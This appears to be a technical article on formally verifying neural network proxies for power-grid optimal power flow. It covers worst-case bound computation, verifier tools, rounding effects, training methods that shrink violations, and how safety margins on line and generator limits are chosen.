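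The combined tool is α,β-CROWN. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once on a graphics processor (GPU). A conventional MILP solver gains much less from a GPU. The tool checks whether a stated property holds over the whole domain and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". If the property is falsified, the tool also gives an input that violates it. "Unknown" means that the bounds were too loose to prove the property and the search found no counterexample in the time allowed.

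### From a yes-or-no answer to megawatts

An engineer who needs the size of the worst violation can repeat the question with different thresholds. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* describes a binary search that does this. It keeps a lower value L and an upper value U, and each query tests the threshold halfway between them. In the two-bus grid, L starts at 0 and U at 40 MW, the bound from interval arithmetic:

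| Query: is the overload always at most... | Answer | L (MW) | U (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW? | Verified | 0 | 20 |
| 10 MW? | Verified | 0 | 10 |
| 5 MW? | Falsified at d = 120, overload 8 MW | 8 | 10 |
| 9 MW? | Verified | 8 | 9 |

With a tolerance of 1 MW, the search stops here and reports 9 MW.

If a query times out, the search raises L to the tested threshold, as it would if the verifier had found a violation there, and leaves U unchanged. Suppose the 10 MW query times out. L becomes 10, and the search goes on to verify 15, 12.5, 11.25 and 10.6 MW before it stops. The reported bound of 10.6 MW is valid, but the true worst case of 8 MW lies below both L and U, even though they are less than 1 MW apart. After a timeout, a small difference between L and U therefore does not show that the bound is close to the true worst case. Showing that requires comparing the bound with the largest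 violation for which there is an actual counterexample. The starting value of U must also be a proven bound, because the search returns it unchanged if every query times out.

### How large a network can engineers verify?

In 2020, Venzke and colleagues verified networks for grids of up to 300 buses on a laptop. Averaged over all seven grids, tightening the neuron limits took 3.4 minutes, and solving the MILPs for generator and line violations took another 1.4 minutes.

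Calculating how far a prediction can be from the optimal dispatch, or how much it can cost, is harder. The solver has to represent the OPF solution as well as the neural network, which adds more binary variables. These calculations took 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid and did not finish within three hours for the 162- and 300-bus grids. In 2024, Chen and colleagues attempted the cost calculation on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour time limit.

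*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) next sped up the calculation by applying α,β-CROWN to a DC-OPF network with 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid. Checking all 68 upper generator limits in one query requires finding the smallest of 68 margins. The smaller of two numbers x and y equals x − max(x − y, 0), which a network can compute with subtraction and a ReLU. The paper therefore adds layers that compare the margins in pairs, so that the network outputs the smallest margin.

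In the test, each load could vary by 25% in either direction, and the generator limits were set at levels between 80% and 120% of their nominal values. At every level up to 110%, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds, compared with 35 to 43 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. At 120%, α,β-CROWN proved within 18 seconds that no violation exists, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The network's worst output therefore exceeds a generator's nominal limit by between 10% and 20%. Proving that no violation exists takes longer than finding one, because a single bad input is enough to show that the network can violate a limit.

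Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, combined the two approaches. They used α,β-CROWN to tighten each neuron's limits l and u, then ran Gurobi on the MILP for up to five hours. Their networks clip every predicted output to the generator's range, so the predictions always respect individual generator limits. The remaining violations are line overloads and imbalances between total generation and demand. In practice, a slack generator would have to absorb the imbalances.

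The table compares these results. For the 2024 networks, the final column gives the worst imbalance as a share of the grid's maximum load.

| Work | Buses | Hidden neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, 2020 | 9 to 300 | 150 | 4.8 minutes on average | No gap |
| Chevalier and colleagues, 2023 | 300 | 1,000 | 18 seconds | Proven at 120% of generator limits |
| Nellikkath and colleagues, 2024 | 300 | 150 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 14.4%, no gap |
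| Same | 793 | 150 | Stopped after 5 hours | Between 29.7% and 61.8% |
| Same | 1,354 | 150 | 2.5 minutes | 24.7%, no gap |
| Same | 2,869 | 300 | Stopped after 5 hours | Between 23.0% and 77.8% |

Grid size alone does not determine how hard the worst case is to calculate. The solver found the worst imbalance on the 1,354-bus grid in under three minutes but could not finish the smaller 793-bus grid in five hours. For line overloads, it took 35 minutes to find that the worst on the 1,354-bus grid was exactly 1.5% of a line's capacity. On the 2,869-bus grid, it could only narrow the worst overload to between 42% and 124%.

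The proven bound depended heavily on how tight the neuron limits were. With limits from interval arithmetic, Gurobi could prove only that the imbalance on the 300-bus grid was at most 41.3% of maximum load. Limits from short MILP runs reduced this to 31.3%, and those from α,β-CROWN led to the exact answer of 14.4%. The bound for the two-bus grid fell from 40 MW to 8 MW for the same reason, although the network had not changed.

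Engineers can reject a network even when the gap between the bounds is wide. On the 2,869-bus grid, the lower bound of 23% corresponds to an imbalance of about 30,500 MW, and the solver found an input that causes it. Tightening the upper bound could not make this network acceptable. To accept a network, engineers need an upper bound below the violation they can tolerate.

The lower figure also takes little computation to find. Nellikkath and colleagues took the 50 worst inputs in their data and repeatedly changed the loads in whichever direction increased the violation. On the 793-bus grid, this raised the largest known imbalance from 8.7% to 28.9% of maximum load. In five hours, the MILP solver found a case only slightly worse, at 29.7%. Engineers can therefore use such a search to discard bad networks before spending hours on a proof.

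### Why AC power flow is harder

With DC-OPF, the grid equations are linear, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. In AC power flow, the power at a bus depends on the product of voltage and current, and a voltage magnitude is the square root of a sum of two squares. These expressions add quadratic constraints to the MILP, which make it much harder to solve exactly. Chevalier and colleagues note that an earlier method for AC-OPF took up to five hours even on small grids.

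In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, what engineers can prove also depends on whether a network predicts generator settings or voltages. A network that predicts generator settings needs a power flow calculation, which repeatedly refines an estimate until it converges, so there is no fixed formula through which to propagate bounds. For such a network, the researchers could bound the generators' active power and voltages, but not the line flows or the voltages at other buses.

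If the network predicts the voltage at every bus, all flows and generator outputs can be calculated directly from these voltages. Checking one line requires only the voltages at its two ends, which makes each query smaller. However, such a network does not meet demand exactly, and the researchers accept a total mismatch of up to 1%. The real grid has to serve the actual loads, so its voltages and flows will differ somewhat from those the certificate covers.

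For products, the researchers use McCormick relaxations, which are four linear inequalities built from the range of each factor. If a voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 pu and a current between 0.4 and 0.8 pu, their product is 0.6 at the midpoints, and the inequalities place it between 0.59 and 0.61. Halving both ranges reduces the error to a quarter, so splitting the domain helps here too. For voltage magnitudes, they use a linear formula that can overestimate the magnitude by up to 8%. A bus at 1 pu might appear to be at 1.08 pu, close to the upper limit that applied in Spain before the 2025 blackout.

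These approximations are fast enough to use during training. For the final check, the researchers applied α,β-CROWN directly to the nonlinear equations, with an extension that chooses where to split curved functions. They tested grids of 57 to 793 buses and networks with three hidden layers of up to 250 neurons each, and call this the first complete verification of large AC-OPF proxies. By "complete" they mean that they calculated a bound for every operating limit; the networks may still violate some limits. A timeout raises the reported bound, so part of the gap between the bound and the test results may come from a loose bound rather than from violations that the tests missed.

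Some AC methods produce only lower bounds on the worst case. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfires. They searched for the loads and fire risks at which the network's choice would force operators to disconnect the most demand, even with the generators adjusted as well as possible. On grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, with networks of up to 9.6 million weights, the search took 1 to 31 seconds. It found cases in which operators would have to disconnect 1.1 to 3.6 times as much demand as in the worst of 100 random samples.

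The search is fast because it simplifies the AC equations in a way that can only understate the harm, then looks for a local maximum. A worse input may therefore exist, so the method can show that a neural network is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe. That proof would require an upper bound on the harm, which the researchers leave to future work. Solvers may improve, since *GEAR* (2026) applies bound propagation on GPUs to bounded continuous nonlinear problems, a class that includes AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF).

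### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is a proof about a set of equations, so it applies to the real grid only if those equations describe the grid and the software that runs on it.

The first limit is that the certificate covers only the declared domain, which in the two-bus grid is demand up to 120 MW. If demand rises to 130 MW, the neural network sends 90 MW over the line and overloads it by 10 MW. The certificate of 8 MW is still correct for the declared domain, but it does not protect the line at this higher demand.

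A change in the layout of the lines has a similar effect. When a line fails or operators switch it off, power takes other paths, and a proof for the old layout no longer applies. Verification can include such changes, but this makes the problem harder to solve. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis added a binary variable for each line so that one problem covered the loss of any single line, but they demonstrated this only on a grid with four buses and a neural network with four ReLUs. The neural network was safe under all six settings of the line limits they tested, but the relaxed problem proved this for only two, and the others would have needed branching. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) instead represents each outage as a bounded change to the neural network's input and calculates a separate bound for each one.

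Errors in the grid model can make the calculated worst case wrong even when the layout is correct. The calculation takes the 80 MW limit of the example line as given. If hot weather reduces the real limit to 75 MW, the same output causes an overload of 13 MW. DC-OPF is an approximation, so real flows also differ from the certified ones. Any later change to the neural network's output, such as a repair step, needs its own proof. The certificate does not show when one of these assumptions has failed, so operators have to detect that separately.

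### Rounding in the deployed software

Verification methods usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such differences invalidated safety proofs. Files in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, do not specify the arithmetic in enough detail to determine the exact result in advance.

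They illustrate the problem with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. But with standard 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong for the deployed program.

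For a flow measured in megawatts, an error of this size is usually harmless. Near 800, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding errors accumulate over many operations, but in small networks they will probably stay far below 1 MW, and a modest safety margin can cover them. Shorter number formats are riskier. In BFloat16, a 16-bit format for AI hardware, neighbouring values near 800 are 4 apart, so storing a flow in megawatts could change it by 2 MW. Even tiny errors can change a switching decision. If a network keeps a line in service when its output is at least 0.5, rounding 0.5 down to 0.4999999 disconnects the line.

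Engineers could in principle verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered correctly in 11% of cases, answered wrongly in 3%, and gave no usable answer in the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference. The researchers conclude that the tools have improved over the years but are not yet ready for this task.

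The verifier also rounds, because MILP solvers accept small deviations from their constraints. Gurobi, for example, by default treats a binary variable of 0.00001 as zero. In the two-bus problem, the inequality r ≤ 40b then allows a negligible error of 0.0004 MW. With u = 100,000 instead of 40, the same tolerance would allow an error of 1 MW. Venzke and colleagues used constants of this size in their cost calculations and checked afterwards that the solutions satisfied the original conditions.

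## Can training make the worst case smaller?

Ordinary training lowers a network's average error over a set of samples. The largest violations lie at the corners of the input domain, which hardly affect that average. Engineers can train the network on a wider domain than it will serve, expand the training data with inputs on which it fails, or include a verified bound in the loss, the number that training minimises. These methods can shrink the worst case, but none sets it to a chosen value, so engineers still have to verify the finished network.

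### Training on a wider domain

If the worst inputs lie at the edge of the training domain, engineers can avoid using the network near that edge. Venzke and colleagues recommend this because narrowing each load's range from 60–100% of its maximum to 68–92% reduced the worst cases on three grids to less than 20% of their original size. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation fell from 997.8 MW to less than 200 MW, which could still be almost 5% of the grid's maximum load.

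The experiment does not show the effect of retraining a network on a wider domain. A grid whose loads vary between 60% and 100% would need a network trained on a range such as 52% to 108%, but the DC-OPF often has no solution above 100%. In the two-bus grid, the line carries up to 80 MW and the generator at bus B produces up to 60 MW, so no dispatch can serve more than 140 MW. A training domain that reached 150 MW would include demands with no correct output to learn. Engineers therefore have the least room to widen the domain at high demand, where the grid is under the most stress.

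A wider domain also spreads the training samples more thinly. The range of use, from 68% to 92%, covers three-fifths of each load's training range. With 99 loads, it fills 0.6⁹⁹, or about one part in 10²², of the domain's volume. If the loads vary independently, almost every training sample has some loads outside the range of use. Engineers may need more samples or a larger network to maintain accuracy inside that range, and a larger network usually takes longer to verify.

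### Adding the inputs on which the network fails

The search described in the previous section repeatedly changes the loads in whichever direction increases the violation. The inputs it finds, called adversarial examples, can also serve as training data. Engineers solve the OPF for each one, add the input and its correct dispatch to the training data, and retrain the network.

In the two-bus grid, a search that starts at a demand of 100 MW moves up to 120 MW, because the overload grows with demand. At 120 MW, the solver sets the cheap generator to 80 MW, while the network sets it to 88 MW. Training the network on the solver's answer at this demand moves the faulty weight from −0.8 towards −1, which reduces the overload at every demand above 80 MW.

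In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a network to classify operating points of a 9-bus grid as safe or unsafe. Retraining it on adversarial examples made it both more accurate and more robust. In *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (2023), Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis studied networks for AC optimal power flow. They added critical data points during training instead of fixing the data set in advance, and report substantially smaller worst-case violations. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes a workflow in which verification results also guide the choice of new samples.

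The method also works for feedback controllers. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes a voltage controller that learns by trial and error. During training, the researchers sometimes replace the next grid state with one shifted in a harmful direction, as an attacker might do by falsifying measurements. They introduce these shifts only after the controller has learned a stable policy, because strong disturbances early in training had made learning unstable. The controller became significantly more robust in their case studies, but training needed more computation.

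Equipment failures are another kind of bad input, with too many combinations to test one by one. A grid with 4,622 nodes has about 6,000 possible single failures, almost 19 million pairs and more than 38 billion triples. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2021) describes a program that searches for the worst failure and adjusts the dispatch to withstand it. The resulting dispatch had smaller violations after double and triple failures than a dispatch from ordinary optimal power flow. The program adjusts a dispatch rather than a neural network's weights, but engineers could use the same search to choose training data.

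Each new training sample requires solving an OPF problem, so active learning aims to choose samples carefully. In *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) choose them according to which limits the optimal dispatch reaches. In the two-bus grid, for example, the slope of the correct output changes at 80 MW because the line reaches its limit. A network trained on few samples beyond such a point tends to predict badly there.

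Li and colleagues began with 2,000 solved samples and added 300 in each round. They first looked for inputs on which the proxy performed badly. A second neural network then picked unsolved inputs that were likely to reach similar limits, and they ran the solver only on those. On an 89-bus grid, their proxy came within 90% of its final performance four rounds earlier than with other sampling methods, which saved at least 1,200 OPF solutions. On grids with 300 and 1,354 buses, the method saved at least 600.

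Li and colleagues measured the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles of the prediction error, not a verified worst case. About 29 of the 288 daily dispatches have errors above the 90th percentile, and the measure does not limit their size. The researchers could lower the 90th percentile further by choosing more of the worst-performing inputs, but a more even mix with random inputs gave the best average.

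No search of this kind guarantees a small worst case. A program that follows the harmful direction may find only a local maximum. An exact search finds the worst input, but after retraining the worst case may move elsewhere in the domain. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) reports that a state-of-the-art model of AC power flow on a 14-bus grid still has adversarial inputs, even with every load held fixed. The researchers expect to find worse inputs once the loads can vary too.

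### From penalties on samples to penalties on the whole domain

Engineers can also add a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output breaks a limit. The simplest version applies the penalty to training samples. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis extended it to demand patterns for which they had not solved the OPF. At these points, the loss measures how far the output is from meeting the conditions for an optimal solution. The worst generator violation fell from 365 to 133 MW on the 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on the 118-bus grid and from 1,725 to 696 MW on the 162-bus grid. Training took almost three times as long, and the mean error on the 118-bus grid rose from 0.68% to 1.24%.

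A penalty on samples has no direct effect on a corner of the input domain that contains no samples. In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (2022), Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore calculated the worst case over the whole domain during training. At each step, they solved the MILP to find the worst input and which neurons were on or off there. They then held the neurons in those states, which left a linear problem whose solution changes smoothly with the weights. The training algorithm could then calculate how to change each weight to reduce the violation.

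The two-bus grid shows why this works. At demand d, the network's output is d − w·max(d − 80, 0), where w is 0.8 after ordinary training. The worst input is 120 MW, where the neuron is on and the overload is 40(1 − w) MW. Raising w by 0.01 reduces this overload by 0.4 MW, and training can continue until w reaches 1 and the overload disappears. This works even if the training data contain no demand near 120 MW.

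Solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) at every training step takes a lot of computing time. The researchers covered only generator limits, on grids of 39 to 162 buses, and also tried a version that needs less computing and starts from an ordinarily trained network. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (first released in October 2025 and since revised), later replaced the exact worst case with a verified bound that is quick to compute.

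### A verified bound in the loss

For each grid, Giraud and colleagues generated 55,000 demand scenarios with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, using 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They trained two networks per grid to predict generator settings and two to predict bus voltages. One network in each pair had a penalty on the verified bound. The other still had a penalty for violations on training samples, so the comparison shows what the bound penalty adds.

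During training, CROWN computes the bounds without the slower search for the best slopes. The penalty averages the bounds over all components of each kind, such as all lines, and then adds up these averages. For the voltage-predicting networks, the penalty covers generators' active and reactive power, line flows and voltages. For the power-predicting networks, it covers the generators' active power and voltages, the only quantities the researchers could bound.

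The researchers introduced the penalty in stages. The first 50 of 1,000 passes through the training data used only the ordinary loss. They then added the bounds on voltages and line currents. After 300 passes, they added the bounds on generator power. Power is a product of voltage and current, so narrowing their ranges first gives a tighter bound on power. After 500 passes, they set half of the weights to zero, which also makes verification easier.

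The table gives results for the voltage-predicting networks. Each cell gives the violation without the penalty on the bound, then the violation with it. All figures are in per unit (pu). For power, 1 pu is 100 MW on the usual base for these grids.

| Violation (pu) | 57-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus | 793-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power, test maximum | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.21 to 1.48 | 3.80 to 3.70 | 0.75 to 0.76 |
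| Active power, verified bound | 68.89 to 0.73 | 70.98 to 2.32 | 171.85 to 17.20 | 3,820 to 4.66 |
| Reactive power, test maximum | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.83 to 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Reactive power, verified bound | 63.06 to 3.90 | 69.34 to 2.53 | 314.31 to 9.22 | 3,559 to 6.72 |
| Line flow, test maximum | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.08 |
| Line flow, verified bound | 10.96 to 0.00 | 8.25 to 0.61 | 5.28 to 0.71 | 38.33 to 2.12 |
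| Voltage, test maximum | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.02 | 0.13 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Voltage, verified bound | 3.44 to 0.13 | 1.32 to 0.38 | 2.73 to 0.37 | 53.0 to 0.35 |

Training lowered every verified bound, most by a factor of more than ten. On the 57-bus grid, the line-flow bound fell from 10.96 to 0.00 pu. This proves that no demand pattern in the domain overloads a line at the voltages the network predicts, though real flows will differ somewhat.

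For the power-predicting networks, the verified bounds started lower and the test maxima barely changed, with one exception:

| Violation (pu) | 57-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus | 793-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power, test maximum | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Active power, verified bound | 2.37 to 1.31 | 6.06 to 1.14 | 29.73 to 16.50 | 38.86 to 4.11 |
| Generator voltage, verified bound | 1.09 to 0.02 | 0.50 to 0.00 | 2.33 to 0.10 | 2.83 to 0.09 |
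| Reactive power, test maximum | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.40 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Line flow, test maximum | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 1.20 to 1.77 | 0.51 to 0.47 |
| Voltage at any bus, test maximum | 0.02 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The exception is the 300-bus grid, where the largest line overload in the tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu. The penalty did not cover line flows in these networks, so it did not discourage the increase. The paper states that the active power bounds fell by at least 55%, but its figures show that they fell by only about 45% on the 57- and 300-bus grids, to about 55% of their original size.

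### Smaller violations or better proofs?

Without the penalty, some of the bounds are too large to be plausible estimates of the true worst case. On the 793-bus grid, the active power bound is 3,820 pu (382,000 MW), about 29 times the grid's total nominal load. The largest violation in 5,000 tests was 75 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute the very large generator bounds mainly to loose relaxations and to time limits, which stopped the searches after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

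A penalty on a loose bound can make a network easier to verify without making it safer. For example, with w = 1.2 in the two-bus grid, the linear bound with a slope of 1 allows an overload of 4 MW that cannot occur. Training with a penalty on this bound would lower w to 1 and the bound to zero, although the true worst overload was already zero.

None of the published figures proves that the penalty reduced the true worst case. Proof would require an upper bound with the penalty that is lower than a violation tests had already found without it. On the 118-bus grid, for example, the true worst active power violation of the voltage-predicting network lies between 1.21 and 70.98 pu without the penalty and between 1.48 and 2.32 pu with it. The penalty may therefore have reduced the worst violation greatly or even increased it slightly.

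The test results do not settle the question either. Of the 16 test maxima for the voltage-predicting networks, nine rose with the penalty, five fell and two stayed the same. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one network for each setting. Also, 5,000 tests rarely reach the corners where the penalty should help most. The 2021 results are stronger evidence that training can reduce true worst cases, because they come from an exact method, but they are for small networks and DC-OPF.

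The bounds may be loose even with the penalty. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the domain towards a single demand pattern, nearly all the bounds for the power-predicting networks fell almost to zero. For the voltage-predicting networks, large bounds remained even on very small domains. The researchers attributed this to the nonlinear equations and the relaxations.

An engineer who needs a certificate still benefits from a better proof. The unpenalised network for the 57-bus grid may never overload a line either, but the verifier could not prove that its worst overload was below 10.96 pu.

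### What the penalty costs

With the penalty, the voltage-predicting networks took 1.12 to 1.42 times as long to train. The largest increase was on the 793-bus grid, from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. The power-predicting networks took about as long to train with the penalty as without it, or slightly less.

The penalty also made the voltage-predicting network for the 793-bus grid worse at meeting demand. The average match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Errors at different buses partly cancel, but the total active power imbalance still rose from 0.8% to 1.3%, above the 1% that the researchers consider acceptable. On the 300-bus grid, however, the match at individual buses improved slightly.

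Local balance is hard to achieve because small voltage errors can cause large power errors. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu causes a current error of about 50 pu. When the penalty pushes voltages and flows into their permitted ranges, it can shift the voltages away from the values that meet demand.

The effect on cost was mixed. For the voltage-predicting networks, cost optimality fell from 99.9% to 98.8% on the 118-bus grid and from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid, but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid.

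Averaging the bounds also lets training lower the average while leaving a few components with large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had bounds below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator had a bound of 10.83%.

The voltage bound of 0.35 pu on the 793-bus grid is far below the original 53.0 pu but still much too large for operation. On a 400 kV network, 0.35 pu is 140 kV. In Spain, where the limit before the 2025 blackout was 435 kV, a violation of that size would mean a voltage of 575 kV, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The true worst case may be much lower than the bound, but it is at least 0.05 pu, or 20 kV, because tests found a violation that large. The researchers accept that the bound may have to fall further before widespread use. They are less concerned about the remaining generator violations, because software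 can clip a generator setting to its limit before sending it. Bus voltages and line flows result from the physics of the whole grid, so software cannot clip them in the same way.

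## How large must a safety margin be?

Training can shrink a neural network's largest error but seldom removes it. To allow for the remaining error, engineers can train the network with a stricter limit than the real one. The difference between the two limits is the safety margin. With a 10 MW margin on an 80 MW line, every dispatch in the training data keeps the flow at or below 70 MW. The trained network's dispatches can then push the flow up to 10 MW above 70 MW without overloading the line.

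### The condition a margin must meet

Let F be the real limit of a line, m the margin, and f(d) the flow that results from the network's output at demand d. Engineers train the network with the limit F − m. The margin is large enough if, for every demand in the input domain,

f(d) − (F − m) ≤ m

This is the same as f(d) ≤ F. The left-hand side is the amount by which the retrained network violates the reduced limit, so the old network's errors do not determine how large m must be.

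In the two-bus grid, the original network overloads the line by up to 8 MW, which suggests a margin of 8 MW. Suppose that the retrained network bends at the reduced limit, as it should, but keeps its faulty weight of −0.8:

ĝ(d) = d − 0.8·max(d − (80 − m), 0)

At the highest demand, 120 MW, the flow is 88 − 0.8m. A margin of 8 MW leaves a flow of 81.6 MW, which still overloads the line by 1.6 MW. Each megawatt of margin lowers the flow by only 0.8 MW, because the network's error also starts at a lower demand. The line needs a margin of 10 MW. If the weight were −0.9, a margin of 4.4 MW would be enough.

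The grid also sets an upper limit on the margin. The generator at bus B produces at most 60 MW, so at a demand of 120 MW the line must carry at least 60 MW. With a margin above 20 MW, the DC-OPF has no solution at that demand, so the neural network has no correct output to learn.

### Why test errors give too small a margin

Engineers could also choose a margin by trial and error, increasing it until the network passes every test. Suppose they test the two-bus network on records in which demand never exceeds 100 MW, and a margin of 5 MW removes every overload. When demand reaches 120 MW, the line still carries 84 MW, so the margin is too small. The tests missed this overload because the records contained no demand that high.

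In *DeepOPF+*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2020) tried five margins on DC-OPF neural networks for four grids. They reduced the line and slack-generator limits by the same percentage and varied each load between 100% and 130% of its default value. The table shows how many of 5,000 test dispatches respected all the real limits.

| Margin | 30-bus | 118-bus | 200-bus | 300-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 75.9% |
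| 0.5% | 94.9% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 78.1% |
| 1.5% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 97.7% | 91.2% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger margins also made the method faster on average, because fewer dispatches needed a repair step. On the 118-bus grid, the speed-up over a conventional solver rose from 143 times with a 0.5% margin to 208 times with a 7% margin.

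A 7% margin passed every test, but Zhao, Pan and colleagues later showed in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) that this margin was not enough. They trained similar networks with a 7% margin for the 30-, 118- and 300-bus grids and again found no violations, this time in 10,000 test patterns per grid. When they searched the whole input domain, the worst violations were 0.7% of the limit on the 30-bus grid, 44% on the 118-bus grid and 253% on the 300-bus grid. The random tests had missed these cases because they occurred with every load at one end of its range.

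### From generator errors to line margins

A proven bound on the network's prediction errors would give a safe margin. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues derived the conversion for DC-OPF. Suppose that no predicted generator output is more than ε megawatts away from the correct output under the reduced limits. For a given line, let Mₖ be the change in flow when bus k injects one more megawatt and the slack generator produces one less. The flow on the line can then be wrong by at most

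ε · Σₖ |Mₖ|

The sum runs over all buses except the slack bus. The slack generator's output can be wrong by up to ε times the number of other generators. In the two-bus grid, both factors are 1, so an error of 10 MW requires a margin of 10 MW.

The factors grow quickly with grid size. The highest line factor was 19 on the 30-bus grid, 52 on the 118-bus grid, 199 on the 200-bus grid and 299 on the 300-bus grid. An error of 1 MW per generator could therefore require a margin of 299 MW on one line. This is more cautious than necessary, because the sum includes buses without a generator, where the network makes no prediction and so no error. The 300-bus grid has 57 generators, and one extra megawatt at a bus changes the flow on a line by at most 1 MW, so the true factor cannot exceed 56. It could reach 56 only if all the errors pushed the flow in the same direction.

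The conversion still needs a value for ε. The paper's formula gives the smallest error that a network of a given size must make on the hardest problem of its kind. A particular network may make larger errors, so a margin based on this formula may be too small. The researchers acknowledged that tight bounds on worst-case error are hard to determine, so they tried fixed margins in their experiments.

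### Preventive learning

The 2021 method, preventive learning, calculates the margin the grid allows and then checks the network against it. Zhao and colleagues kept the name DeepOPF+ for its application to DC-OPF. They first discard any limits that no permitted combination of demand and dispatch could reach, because those limits need no margin. The network then predicts the output of every generator except the slack generator.

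**The largest margin.** For a given demand pattern, a solver looks for the dispatch that stays as far as possible from its nearest limit, measuring each distance as a percentage of the limit. It then looks for the demand pattern at which this distance is smallest. In symbols, the largest admissible margin is

Δ = min over demands d, of max over dispatches x, of min over limits j, of (eⱼ − gⱼ(x, d)) / |eⱼ|

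where eⱼ is a limit and gⱼ is the quantity it restricts. In the two-bus grid, the hardest demand is 120 MW. The best dispatch there takes 68.6 MW from the cheap generator and 51.4 MW from the slack generator. This leaves 11.4 MW free on the line and 8.6 MW at the slack generator, or 14.3% of each limit. The line alone could have a margin of 20 MW, or 25%, but a uniform percentage also takes capacity from the slack generator.

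For DC-OPF, this calculation becomes a MILP. If the solver stops early, its lower bound on Δ is safe to use, because a smaller margin still leaves a solution for every demand. In the tests, the solver found the exact answer for each grid in less than 20 minutes. The largest allowable margins were 7.0% for the 30-bus grid, 16.7% for the 118-bus grid and 21.6% for the 300-bus grid.

**A sufficient network size.** A program next adjusts the weights to reduce the worst violation over the whole domain, using a MILP to find the worst input at each step. If the network exceeds the reduced limits by no more than Δ, it respects the real limits everywhere. Otherwise, the program doubles the number of neurons in each layer and tries again. In the tests, the initial networks were large enough, with 56, 224 and 448 hidden neurons for the three grids. The resulting networks are already guaranteed to respect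 the limits, but the procedure ignores cost, and on the 118-bus grid the dispatches cost 2.42% more than the optimum.

**Training on the worst inputs.** To lower the cost, the researchers start again from a network trained in the ordinary way with a margin no larger than Δ. A MILP finds the input with the largest violation. If the network exceeds the reduced limits by more than the margin, a solver calculates the correct dispatch for this input and for 100 inputs within 1% of it. The program adds these to the training data, retrains the network and searches again, until the worst violation of the reduced limits is no larger than the margin. With a 7% margin, the program needed one round on the 30-bus grid and at most 52 rounds on any grid.

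The next table gives results for heavy load, between 115% and 130% of default. The networks without a margin were trained with a penalty for violations. The 3% and 7% columns show the extra cost of the dispatch and the speed-up over the conventional solver Pypower.

| Grid | No margin: dispatches within limits | No margin: worst violation | 3% margin | 7% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 88.1% | 5.4% | 0.04%, 92 times | 0.09%, 93 times |
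| 118-bus | 54.9% | 44.8% | 0.19%, 226 times | 0.41%, 228 times |
| 300-bus | 78.4% | 443.0% | 0.03%, 136 times | 0.06%, 138 times |

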